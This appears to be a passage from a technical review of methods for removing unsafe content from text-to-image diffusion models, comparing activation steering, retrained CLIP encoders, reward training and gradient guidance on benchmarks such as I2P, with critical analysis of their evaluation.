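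However, only the unclipped version can be built into the model's weights, so a developer who wants to make steering impossible to switch off has to accept the side effect or use a lower β.

### How well the sign detects a concept

Clipping uses the sign of the projection to decide whether a patch contains the concept. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *RASteer* with a vector meant to erase Sonic the Hedgehog while keeping Snoopy. The rule wrongly steered 65% of the activations from pictures of Snoopy and missed 21% of those from pictures of Sonic. In one example, Snoopy turned into an ordinary dog.

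One reason is that the vector for Sonic includes features that other cartoon characters share. Another may be that zero is an arbitrary boundary. *MidSteer* proves that unclipped steering with β = 1 is the least disruptive linear way to erase a concept, but only if the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. If ordinary patches average +0.3 along the steering vector, the rule will treat most of them as containing the concept.

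RASteer is meant to fix the problem of shared features. It computes vectors for the concepts to keep and measures the share o of the erasure vector's squared length that lies in the directions they span. It then removes a fraction 1 − o of that overlapping part from the erasure vector. If o is 0.2, for example, it removes 80% of the overlap. It removes a smaller fraction when the overlap is large, because removing most of it would leave little of the vector. For nudity, the concepts to keep were a person, a dog, a car, a pizza, a train and a bench.

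RASteer clips too, but its nudity count on Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 4 at β = 3 to 16 at β = 4. Either these small counts vary by chance or very strong steering has side effects that clipping doesn't prevent.

### Results for the seven harm categories

For the full I2P test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gaintseva and colleagues used one vector averaged over the harm categories. The table gives the percentage of pictures that Q16 or NudeNet flagged, and how much each version reduced that percentage.

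| Category | No removal | Without clipping | With clipping | Reduction without clipping | Reduction with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2 | 35.5 | 29.0 | 20% | 34% |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 29.85 | 25.61 | 20% | 32% |
| Violence | 46.3 | 32.54 | 27.78 | 30% | 40% |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 26.10 | 26.22 | 46% | 45% |
| Sexual | 60.2 | 22.99 | 20.73 | 62% | 66% |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 38.43 | 34.00 | 35% | 43% |
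| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 21.46 | 17.61 | 46% | 56% |
| Overall | 48.9 | 28.94 | 25.58 | 41% | 48% |

With clipping, CASteer cut the overall share of pictures flagged by nearly half, to about one in four. The share was still 34% for shocking prompts and 29% for hate prompts.

Clipping accounts for 3.4 percentage points of the overall fall, which is unlikely to be chance. The two steered rates for sexual prompts correspond to exactly 214 and 193 pictures out of the category's 931 prompts, so Gaintseva and colleagues probably generated one picture per prompt. That would make 4,703 pictures in each version, giving a standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance gap) of about 0.9 points.

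The results for individual categories are less certain. Clipping lowered the rate for hate by 6.5 points, but the standard error is about four points because there are so few hate prompts. In the other categories, the standard error is around two points, and the differences range from almost nothing for self-harm to 4.8 points for violence. The main evidence that clipping helps is that it lowered the rate in six of the seven categories.

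CASteer with clipping has the lowest overall rate of inappropriate content in the comparison, but it has the lowest rate in only three categories, which are sexual, shocking and illegal activity. Receler has lower rates than CASteer in the other four. SLD and ESD-u also have lower rates than CASteer for hate and harassment. Even Forget-Me-Not, which hardly changed the overall rate, has a slightly lower rate for harassment, at 25.0%.

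CASteer's overall rate is 25.58% and Receler's is 27.0%, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors. CASteer's lead depends on sexual prompts, where the rates are 20.73% and 29.4%. The simple average of the other six categories is 26.7% for CASteer and 26.4% for Receler. Without clipping, CASteer does worse than Receler overall. Receler's figures come from Huang and colleagues' own earlier test, so small differences in set-up could affect the comparison as much as the methods do.

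I2P gives CASteer the same advantage as it gives SLD and UCE. At least six of the 11 words that the CASteer paper lists for removing harmful content, including "hate", "suffering" and "bodily fluids", were also search terms for the benchmark. None of the 11 words names theft, drugs or vandalism, yet illegal activity had the second-largest reduction. Perhaps the averaged vector removes a general grimness that Q16 also responds to.

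Gaintseva and colleagues repeated the test on SDXL and SANA, again with β = 2 but with steering vectors from the models' one-step versions.

| Category | SDXL, no removal | SDXL, without clipping | SDXL, with clipping | SANA, no removal | SANA, without clipping | SANA, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 39.4 | 23.8 | 20.8 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 35.0 |
| Harassment | 33.0 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 |
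| Violence | 43.7 | 25.9 | 24.7 | 49.3 | 40.3 | 35.6 |
| Self-harm | 42.4 | 24.3 | 24.1 | 49.4 | 39.5 | 30.2 |
| Sexual | 45.3 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 36.6 | 32.6 | 22.3 |
| Shocking | 49.6 | 32.0 | 30.8 | 57.9 | 50.1 | 39.5 |
| Illegal activity | 36.0 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 42.5 | 36.9 | 25.7 |
| Overall | 41.97 | 27.2 | 26.6 | 46.1 | 40.1 | 30.5 |

Clipping lowered the overall rate of inappropriate content by 0.6 points on SDXL and by 9.6 points on SANA. Without clipping, steering did not reduce hate or harassment on SANA. The benefit may differ because the two models have different shares of patches with negative projections.

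SDXL is also an exception to the usual pattern, in which sexual content falls the most. With clipping, sexual prompts had the smallest reduction of any category (29%) and hate had the largest (47%). Nudity may be easier to remove in general, but not with every model and vector.

### Nudity on its own

CASteer's results look much better when nudity is the only target. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts in the I2P pictures without steering, 12 with unclipped steering and 7 with clipping. These are reductions of 98% and 99%, compared with 41% and 48% for the overall inappropriate rate. The seven detections with clipping were four female breasts, two sets of buttocks and one male genital area.

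These figures come from a different steering vector, which Gaintseva and colleagues built for nudity alone from pairs of prompts such as "boys talking, nudity" and "boys talking". The full test used an averaged vector in which nudity is only one of the concepts. With clipping, that vector left 193 flagged pictures from sexual prompts alone. The scoring also differed, because Q16 can flag a picture in which NudeNet detects nothing. The two tests therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from averaging and how much from Q16.

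Wu and colleagues repeated the nudity test with the clipped version of CASteer, which reduced detections by 96%, from 612 to 24. Their own method, RASteer, left 13. Their test broadly confirms CASteer's result for nudity, even though they had a rival method to promote. The two groups' results differ sharply for SAeUron, the method based on a sparse autoencoder. It left 18 detections in Gaintseva and colleagues' table but 372 in the table by Wu and colleagues, who used default settings for every rival method. ESD-u had similar counts in both tables, at 121 and 113.

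Removing nudity did little measurable damage to ordinary pictures. On 30,000 COCO captions, the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 were as follows.

| Version | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| Without clipping | 13.28 | 30.69 |
| With clipping | 13.02 | 31.09 |

Clipping gave slightly better scores on both measures. The FID was lower than the original model's, but individual pictures can still change. Wu and colleagues compared CASteer's pictures with the original model's for the same captions and seeds, using LPIPS, which measures visible difference and is zero for identical pictures. CASteer scored 0.351 and RASteer 0.304. All these scores are for the nudity vector, so they don't measure the averaged vector's effect on ordinary pictures.

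Scaling the strength to the projection seems to matter more for image quality than clipping. When Gaintseva and colleagues instead subtracted the nudity vector from every patch at a fixed strength of 2, the FID rose to about 55 with or without clipping.

### Steering only when activations look unsafe

CASteer decides patch by patch. Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), which Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) released in March 2026, instead makes one decision for a whole layer at each step. It averages the layer's activations over all positions to get a single vector z̄, then changes every activation z by the same amount:

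z_new = z + α · C(z̄) · [T(z̄) − z̄]

C is a gate that equals 1 if the average looks unsafe and 0 otherwise. When C is 0, the layer works as usual. T is a transport map, a function that turns an unsafe activation into a similar safe one, and α sets the steering strength.

To train the map, the researchers had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write 2,300 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safe and one unsafe. In one pair, a person has a spiderweb tattoo on an elbow, and the unsafe version adds a swastika. The pairs cover 23 kinds of content, from racism to counterfeiting. The map is a small neural network, and training minimizes

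‖z_safe − T(z_unsafe)‖ + λ‖z_safe − T(z_safe)‖

The first part trains the map to move unsafe activations to their safe counterparts. The second penalizes any change to activations that are already safe, so the map learns to limit how much it changes them even without a gate.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared three gates. The simplest opens when every number in z̄ falls within the range typical of unsafe prompts, which amounts to drawing a box around the unsafe activations. Another draws a flat boundary between safe and unsafe activations. The third draws an ellipsoid around the unsafe ones and opens when

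(z̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z̄ − μ) ≤ η

where μ is the average unsafe activation, Σ describes how unsafe activations vary, and η sets the size of the ellipsoid.

Training used 90% of the pairs, which left about 230 unsafe prompts for testing. ShieldGemma 2, a safety classifier, labeled the pictures safe or unsafe. On Z-Image, a recent diffusion model, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 33.91% to 6.96%, or from 78 pictures to 16. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 0.35 to 0.33.

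This is a large reduction, but the 6.96% comes from a run with no gate, in which the map acted on every prompt. The test was also fairly easy, because the unsafe prompts state the harm explicitly, unlike many in I2P, and come from the same generator and the same 23 subjects as the training pairs.

The table shows the effect of the gate by comparing runs that are otherwise identical. It covers CAT's neural network and an older linear map, which only rescales and shifts each number. It also includes the other model in the study, Infinity, which is not a diffusion model but an autoregressive one that predicts a picture piece by piece.

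| Model | Map | Strength | Gate | Unsafe pictures, no gate | Unsafe pictures, gate | CLIP score, no gate | CLIP score, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | Linear | 0.25 | Box | 3.04% | 2.61% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Z-Image | Neural network | 1 | Flat boundary | 6.96% | 7.39% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Infinity | Linear | 1 | Box | 0.00% | 13.48% | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Infinity | Neural network | 0.5 | Box | 2.17% | 4.78% | 0.08 | 0.32 |

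On Infinity, steering without a gate removed nearly all the unsafe pictures but ruined ordinary ones. Their CLIP score fell to 0.08, from 0.33 for the original model, which means they had almost nothing to do with their captions. The box gate restored much of the quality but let more unsafe pictures through. With the neural network this was worthwhile, since unsafe pictures rose only from 5 to 11 out of 230.

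On Z-Image, the gates in these runs brought no such benefit, and other gates failed completely. With the ellipsoid gate, 34.78% of pictures were unsafe at every strength and with every map, as if the gate never opened. The flat boundary did even worse with the linear map at a strength of 0.5: the unsafe rate stayed at 33.91%, the same as without steering, but the CLIP score on harmless captions was 0.08. Taken at face value, these results mean that the gate opened for the harmless prompts and stayed shut for the unsafe ones.

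The best results also depend on precise settings. On Infinity, the rate was 4.78% with a λ of 0.5, but 23.48% with 0.25 and 23.91% with 0.75, using the same gate and strength. The researchers tried dozens of combinations on the same test prompts, and picking the best ones afterwards tends to make a method look better than it is.

Averaging over a whole layer may be part of the problem. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss unsafe details in one part of a picture, such as a small swastika in a large scene. CASteer avoids this by applying its rule to each patch separately, but the result for each patch then depends on a single projection.

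Z-Image's results also depended on which part of the model was steered. Steering only the image-processing part left 35.65% of pictures unsafe, about the same as no steering. Steering only the text-processing part left 2.17% unsafe, compared with 6.96% from steering both. Changing how the model processes text may be enough for prompts that state the harm openly, but I2P's indirect prompts would be a harder test.

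## Guidance by the CLIP model

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the CLIP model's text encoder to process prompts. (CASteer's "clip" column is unrelated to this model.) Developers can retrain the encoder to handle unsafe prompts differently. They can also use CLIP's scores as a reward when training the image generator, or use its gradients to adjust an image during generation.

### Safe-CLIP

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, retrained both halves of CLIP to give an unsafe input the embedding of a similar safe one. If T₀ is the original text encoder, T the retrained one and c(t) the text t without its unsafe content, the aim is

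T(t) ≈ T(c(t)) ≈ T₀(c(t))

The left side makes the encoder ignore the unsafe content. The right side keeps the encoder close to the original on clean text, so Stable Diffusion can use the new encoder without further training.

Training needs matching safe and unsafe examples. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences and used it to rewrite COCO captions as unsafe ones. A diffusion model trained on explicit material then generated a picture for each unsafe caption. The resulting dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 sets, each with a safe caption, its photograph, an unsafe caption and its generated picture. One term of the training loss is −cos(T(t*), T₀(t)), where T is the text encoder being trained and T₀ is the original encoder. This term is lowest when the new embedding of the unsafe caption t* points in the same direction as the original embedding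 of the safe caption t. Other terms do the same for pictures and keep safe inputs near their original embeddings.

The table gives the percentage of pictures that Q16 or NudeNet flagged, with five pictures per prompt.

| Category | I2P, original CLIP | I2P, Safe-CLIP | ViSU, original CLIP | ViSU, Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 41.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 32.4 | 21.1 | 17.8 | 2.9 |
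| Violence | 43.7 | 26.7 | 30.4 | 3.9 |
| Self-harm | 42.1 | 26.8 | 19.5 | 4.6 |
| Sexual | 24.8 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 4.1 |
| Shocking | 52.2 | 32.7 | 26.9 | 2.9 |
| Illegal activity | 35.7 | 21.4 | 23.5 | 3.3 |
| Overall | 35.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 3.6 |

Safe-CLIP cut the overall rate by 86% on ViSU's test prompts but by only 38% on I2P. The ViSU prompts come from the same language model as the training captions, and they describe harmful content explicitly. GPT-3.5 classified 79.1% of them as unsafe, compared with 13.9% of I2P's prompts, and the encoder has little to redirect when the text of a prompt isn't unsafe.

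Adding Safe-CLIP to weaker safeguards also helped. On I2P, it lowered the rate of inappropriate images from 24.4% to 18.9% with negative prompts and from 25.6% to 19.8% with SLD's Weak setting. With the Strong setting, the overall rate barely changed (13.5% to 13.0%), and five of the seven categories got slightly worse. One possible reason is that ViSU's categories are nearly the same as the 20 terms in SLD's unsafe text, so Safe-CLIP may weaken the direction SLD relies on.

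*SafeR-CLIP* (2025), which introduced a rival encoder, reports similar or better results for Safe-CLIP, with average rates of 16.1% on I2P and 4.4% on ViSU.

### ShieldCLIP

Safe-CLIP's training treats every generated caption and picture as unsafe, which is often wrong. A caption about fraud may lead to a picture of an ordinary office. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Safe-CLIP's, introduces a larger dataset, ViSUv2, and labels each generated caption and picture separately. Both were unsafe in only 52.3% of the pairs. In 30.5% an unsafe caption had a safe picture, in 8.4% a safe caption had an unsafe picture, and in 8.8% both were safe.

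ShieldCLIP's training depends on these labels. It keeps the embedding of a safe caption or picture fixed and moves the embedding of an unsafe one towards that of its real, safe counterpart. If only one half of a generated pair is unsafe, training also moves its embedding towards that of the safe half. If both are unsafe, training requires their embeddings to keep matching each other as they move.

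The next table compares ShieldCLIP with DES and SafetyDPO on the ViSU prompts. DES also retrains the text encoder so that unsafe prompts move away from their usual embeddings. SafetyDPO trains the diffusion model on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures to make the safe one more likely. The figures are percentages of pictures that Q16 or NudeNet flagged.

| Category | No removal | Safe-CLIP | SafetyDPO | DES | ShieldCLIP |
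|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 26.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Harassment | 18.1 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Violence | 31.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Self-harm | 19.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Sexual | 23.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Shocking | 29.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Illegal activity | 23.5 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Overall | 24.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

ShieldCLIP has the lowest rates of violence, self-harm, shocking images and illegal activity. DES does slightly better on hate and sexual content, and SafetyDPO on harassment. The differences between ShieldCLIP and DES are mostly small, and the prompts are easy and explicit.

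The I2P result is more impressive because those prompts are less direct. The overall rate fell from 38.1% to 3.5% with ShieldCLIP, compared with 3.9% for DES, 11.4% for SafetyDPO and 21.8% for Safe-CLIP. To separate the effect of the new data from that of the new training method, Poppi and colleagues tried all four combinations. These are the I2P rates in percent:

| Training method | Trained on ViSU | Trained on ViSUv2 |
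|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8 | 8.1 |
| ShieldCLIP | 7.4 | 3.5 |

Either change alone removed most of the flagged pictures that Safe-CLIP had left.

ShieldCLIP seems to degrade ordinary pictures moderately. On COCO captions, it raised the FID from 14.7 to 17.8, while Safe-CLIP raised it to 15.7 and SafetyDPO to 20.9. But most of ShieldCLIP's safe training captions also come from COCO, so this test covers the kind of prompt that the training specifically protects. The damage appears greater elsewhere. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy at naming the dishes in Food-101, a collection of food photographs, fell from 88.1% to 79.5%. The encoder might also make dark but harmless artistic prompts blander, which COCO captions wouldn't reveal.

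### CLIP as a training reward

SafeDiffusion-R1, released in May 2026, trains the U-Net but not the text encoder. For each training prompt, the model generates 16 pictures, and a reward function scores them. Training then makes pictures that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

If the reward were simply the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt, an unsafe prompt would reward the most explicit picture. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, therefore shift the prompt's embedding before they compare it with the picture. They average the embeddings of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and of three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". The safe direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

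v_safe = (z̄_safe − z̄_unsafe) / ‖z̄_safe − z̄_unsafe‖

A prompt with embedding z_T counts as unsafe if z_T · v_safe is negative. For such a prompt, the reward for a picture with embedding z_I is

r = z_I · z_T′, where z_T′ = (z_T + α · v_safe) / ‖z_T + α · v_safe‖

The strength α is 0.5. For other prompts, the reward is z_I · z_T. The published pseudocode leaves out this distinction and shifts every prompt. The embeddings come from HPSv2, a CLIP-based model that predicts which pictures people prefer.

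Suppose embeddings have two numbers, v_safe is (1, 0), and an unsafe prompt is at (−0.6, 0.8). Without the shift, an explicit picture at the same point as the prompt would score 1, the maximum, and a milder picture at (0, 1) would score 0.8. The shift moves the prompt to about (−0.12, 0.99). The explicit picture then scores 0.87 and the milder one 0.99, so training favors the milder one.

The shift affects only the reward. The finished model receives the original prompt and generates pictures in the usual way, so SafeDiffusion-R1 is a form of concept erasure even though its developers call the reward "steering". The table gives its I2P results as percentages, along with those of a variant that penalizes unsafe content without using safe phrases.

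| Category | No removal | SafeDiffusion-R1 | Unsafe phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2 | 16.0 | 30.7 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.1 | 39.6 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.3 | 32.0 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.9 | 36.8 |
| Sexual | 60.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 14.6 | 26.2 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.0 | 40.4 |
| Overall | 48.9 | 18.1 | 33.4 |

The unsafe training prompts were mainly about nudity, yet violence and hate fell by more than 60%, which suggests that the safe direction covers more than clothing. However, the figures for the original model again come from Huang and colleagues' 2023 test, which counted a picture if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. Kumar and colleagues describe using only Q16. If they left out NudeNet, the table overstates the improvement, particularly for sexual prompts, because Q16 is poor at recognizing pornography.

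The paper's abstract also combines the best results of two different models. It reports an inappropriate rate of 18.07% and a drop in detections of nude body parts from 646 to 15. The model with the 18.07% rate had 31 detections. The variant without safe phrases had 15, but a third of its I2P pictures were inappropriate.

Kumar and colleagues tested training without the shift, but only for nudity. On 2,258 nudity prompts, the average NudeNet score stayed above 0.6 throughout training without the shift and fell almost to zero with it. One of the other rewards they tried multiplied the CLIP score for unsafe prompts by −1. It lowered the average unsafe score from 0.99 to 0.018 but badly degraded the images, raising the FID from 90.91 to 167.49. With the shifted reward, the unsafe score was 0.002 and the FID was 98.52. These results show that the shift matters for nudity, but not how much of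 the fall in the other categories is due to it.

### CLIP gradients during generation

CLIP can also guide a single picture without any change to the generator's weights. At step t, the sampler has only a noisy latent zₜ, but it can estimate the finished latent by removing all the predicted noise at once:

ẑ₀ = [zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε(zₜ, t, p)] / √αₜ

Here αₜ comes from the noise formula, not from the reward. The decoder turns ẑ₀ into a rough picture, and CLIP measures how similar the picture is to a text describing harmful content. The gradient of this similarity shows which small changes would reduce it. The sampler makes such a change and continues.

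The change can apply to the latent itself or to the text embedding c. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, choose the embedding:

c ← c + ρ · ∇g

where g is the negative CLIP similarity to the harmful text, the gradient is with respect to c, and ρ sets the strength. They argue that direct changes to the latent follow CLIP's score too literally and can produce pictures the model would not normally draw. Changing the embedding keeps the result closer to the model's usual output.

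Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test for each I2P category in *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*. Because they used the one-step model SDXL-Turbo, they applied the gradient to the starting noise, 50 times. The harmful text listed the same 20 terms as SLD's. They compared ordinary CLIP with Latent-CLIP, a version they trained to process latents directly, without decoding the picture each time. The results, measured with Q16 and NudeNet, are given here in percent.

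| Category | No guidance | Ordinary CLIP | Latent-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 48 | 26 | 24 |
| Harassment | 29 | 17 | 15 |
| Violence | 30 | 21 | 16 |
| Self-harm | 38 | 22 | 18 |
| Sexual | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| Shocking | 44 | 29 | 23 |
| Illegal activity | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| Overall | 32 | 19 | 16 |

Guidance cut the overall rate of inappropriate content by 41% with ordinary CLIP and by half with Latent-CLIP. With Latent-CLIP, sexual content fell least, proportionally, perhaps because its rate was only 17% without guidance. The method is slow, taking about 9 seconds per picture with Latent-CLIP, compared with 0.12 seconds without guidance.

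Becker and colleagues also list SLD, with an overall rate of 13%, and conclude that their method comes close to it. But all eight SLD figures are identical to the ones Schramowski and colleagues published for the Strong setting on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures probably come from that older test, on a different model, so they don't show which method would work better on SDXL-Turbo.

### When CLIP grades CLIP

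Q16 classifies pictures by their CLIP embeddings, which makes all these results less reliable. If the embeddings don't capture a hate symbol, for example, a CLIP reward won't discourage it and Q16 may not flag it. Optimization makes this worse, because fifty gradient steps or many hours of training could produce pictures that CLIP scores as safer but that look no safer to people.

A retrained text encoder carries less of this risk, because nothing optimizes the pictures against a CLIP score. But Q16 and NudeNet, which were used to evaluate ShieldCLIP, were also used to label which of its training pictures were unsafe. Poppi and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that checks pictures against a written safety policy. The table compares the I2P rates from both evaluations, in percent.

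| Category | Q16/NudeNet, no removal | Q16/NudeNet, Safe-CLIP | Q16/NudeNet, ShieldCLIP | LlavaGuard, no removal | LlavaGuard, Safe-CLIP | LlavaGuard, ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40.5 | 24.7 | 4.5 | 16.1 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Harassment | 32.4 | 20.5 | 4.0 | 16.6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Violence | 42.0 | 24.4 | 4.1 | 33.4 | 16.9 | 2.7 |
| Self-harm | 40.0 | 21.3 | 3.0 | 19.7 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
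| Sexual | 24.1 | 13.6 | 1.8 | 44.7 | 25.1 | 1.1 |
| Shocking | 50.8 | 27.9 | 4.4 | 28.0 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| Illegal activity | 36.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 15.2 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Overall | 38.1 | 21.8 | 3.5 | 24.8 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

LlavaGuard's rates for the original model differ widely from those of Q16 and NudeNet, especially on hate and sexual content, but the measured improvement is similar. ShieldCLIP cut the overall rate by 91% according to Q16 and NudeNet and by 93% according to LlavaGuard. If Q16 had been scoring the retrained encoders too favorably, their reductions should have been smaller under LlavaGuard. However, LlavaGuard belongs to the LLaVA family of models, and the original LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder. LlavaGuard may therefore miss some of the same content as CLIP, even though it is independent of ShieldCLIP's training labels.

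Twenty annotators compared ShieldCLIP's pictures with those of Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and SafetyDPO on ViSUv2 prompts, without knowing which method had made each picture. With ties split equally, each of the other three methods received 10% to 12% of the safety preferences against ShieldCLIP. The comparison didn't include DES, the closest competitor. SafetyDPO's share was 10.2%, so at most 20.4% of its comparisons were ties, and the annotators thought one picture was safer in the rest. Yet the classifiers Q16 and NudeNet had flagged only 2.8% of SafetyDPO's pictures from these prompts and 1.0% of ShieldCLIP's. Either the annotators saw harmful content that the classifiers missed, or they were choosing the milder of two acceptable pictures.

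The best evidence for CLIP gradients from a different kind of judge than Q16 concerns violence. Na and colleagues guided pictures away from the text "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror" and used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to assess whether they were safe. On 250 Ring-A-Bell prompts, the share of safe pictures rose from 4% to 77% with SDXL and from 11% to 70% with FLUX. The gains therefore don't depend on Q16, although roughly a quarter of the pictures were still unsafe.

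SafeDiffusion-R1's nudity results come from NudeNet, which doesn't use CLIP. Its results for the other harms, like most of Becker and colleagues' results, come from Q16, which does. These two methods also optimize most directly against CLIP's representation of an image, so checking their figures for hate, violence and self-harm with an evaluator that doesn't use CLIP is more important than checking ShieldCLIP's.

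## Independent comparisons under one protocol

Nearly all the results so far come from teams testing their own method. In three studies, teams instead put many methods, none of them their own, through the same test. The most detailed of the three on inappropriate content is by Chen and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

### Thirteen variants and one list of words

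Chen and colleagues tested 13 variants of ten methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The only method not already mentioned is SPM, which trains small add-on modules and weakens their effect on prompts whose meaning is far from the target.

Every text-based method received the same 14 target words and phrases: four for nudity (such as "sex"), five for violence (such as "corpse") and five for horror (such as "distorted face"). Methods that train on pictures received 600 generated from those words. Each variant then produced 8,015 pictures from four prompt sets: I2P, the 4chan sentences, the template phrases and 404 prompts from Lexica. The researchers used a visual question-answering model, chosen for its agreement with human labels, to check each picture for nudity, violence and horror. They counted a picture as unsafe if the model detected any of the three.

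The table gives the erasure proportions as percentages. Chen and colleagues don't publish the underlying counts, but all 13 I2P figures fit a starting count of 2,204 unsafe pictures, or 47% of the total. The residual rates in the last column are calculated from that count.

| Method | I2P | 4chan | Lexica | Template | Residual rate on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 91.8 | 97.0 | 86.4 | 92.2 | 3.8 |
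| SLD-Strong | 81.5 | 83.1 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 8.7 |
| Negative prompt | 73.6 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 56.3 | 12.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.5 | 59.5 | 75.4 | 81.1 | 13.8 |
| SalUn | 62.2 | 78.0 | 46.6 | 78.9 | 17.7 |
| SLD-Medium | 60.0 | 69.0 | 49.3 | 47.3 | 18.7 |
| Li and colleagues' vector | 57.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 51.5 | 19.8 |
| MACE | 33.1 | 10.4 | 37.4 | 66.7 | 31.4 |
| Concept ablation | 27.5 | 39.0 | 19.7 | 35.7 | 34.0 |
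| UCE | 23.3 | 25.5 | 29.6 | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| ESD-x | 10.1 | −5.4 | 10.1 | 14.1 | 42.1 |
| SPM | 6.6 | −0.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 43.8 |
| ESD-u | 6.4 | −1.2 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 43.9 |

Steering methods take the top three places on I2P. The plain negative prompt beats SLD's Medium setting, as it narrowly did in the SLD developers' own table. Among the methods that change the model's weights, AdvUnlearn does best, but it needed ten hours of training for a single concept, compared with about one minute for MACE.

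Three methods have negative scores on the 4chan prompts, but the increases in unsafe pictures are small. The percentages fit a starting count of 662 unsafe pictures out of 1,500, with increases of three for SPM, eight for ESD-u and 36 for ESD-x. (The judge flags far more 4chan pictures than the human experts did.) If the pictures were independent, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 27. The safest reading is that these methods had no useful effect on 4chan prompts, rather than a harmful one.

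### Why ESD does so badly

ESD's developers reported that it removed 83% of nudity cases at their mildest setting. Chen and colleagues found that ESD-u removed 6% of unsafe pictures. They attribute the poor results of ESD and similar methods to settings that suit one concept but don't carry over to others. An earlier version of their study, *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges using the same settings for every target, although different targets may need different ones.

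The target was arguably unfair to ESD, which was designed to erase a word or short phrase, not 14 terms from three themes. Other results in the same study support this. When the only target was the word "nudity", ESD-u removed 72% of the nude pictures on I2P, which is not far from its developers' figure. With all four nudity words as the target, it removed 64%.

The long list can't be the whole explanation, though, because ESD-u also did badly on the other themes when it had only one theme to erase. It removed 15% of violent pictures with a two-word target and 7% of horror pictures. Horror matters most to the overall score. The published percentages fit starting counts of 1,617 pictures with horror, 986 with nudity and 347 with violence, and some pictures belong to more than one group. If three separate ESD-u models each dealt with their own theme at these rates, they would clear about 30%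 of the flags. So the move from nudity to a mixture dominated by horror accounts for most of the fall from 72%, and combining the themes in one model accounts for much of the rest. (This is a rough calculation, since a picture flagged for two themes stays unsafe until both are gone.)

The 14-word list hurt ESD but not SLD, perhaps because the two families use the list differently. ESD trains on the target text and relies on the effect carrying over to other prompts, but few real prompts resemble one long string of words. SLD steers away from the whole string whatever the prompt, so it doesn't depend on this carryover.

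The list also helped text-based methods somewhat, because the judge's questions used the same 14 words. The earlier version, which also covered hateful and political content, shows how much the wording matters by comparing the researchers' own list with the 20 terms from SLD.

| Method | Erasure proportion, researchers' list | Erasure proportion, SLD's list |
|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 90% | 63% |
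| SLD-Strong | 76% | 51% |
| AdvUnlearn | 71% | 57% |
| Negative prompt | 66% | 42% |
| UCE | 30% | −4% |
| ESD-u | 12% | 5% |

Part of SLD-Max's 92% therefore comes from using a target that names exactly what the judge checks for. Its developers measured a 77% reduction with their own list and classifiers. The ESD result suggests that entering a long list of words and keeping the default settings may work poorly, but it provides little evidence of how well ESD can erase one concept.

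### Horror is the hardest theme to erase

Chen and colleagues also ran each method on one theme at a time. The next table gives the erasure proportions on I2P in percent. These runs used the full word list for each theme, and 1,000 training pictures for the methods that use them.

| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 97.0 | 99.4 | 90.0 |
| SLD-Strong | 91.0 | 96.8 | 82.7 |
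| Negative prompt | 83.1 | 94.5 | 74.2 |
| SLD-Medium | 67.2 | 87.6 | 68.3 |
| SalUn | 97.1 | 95.4 | 45.6 |
| Li and colleagues' vector | 83.8 | 65.7 | 52.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72.1 | 94.2 | 44.7 |
| Concept ablation | 47.7 | 78.7 | 25.6 |
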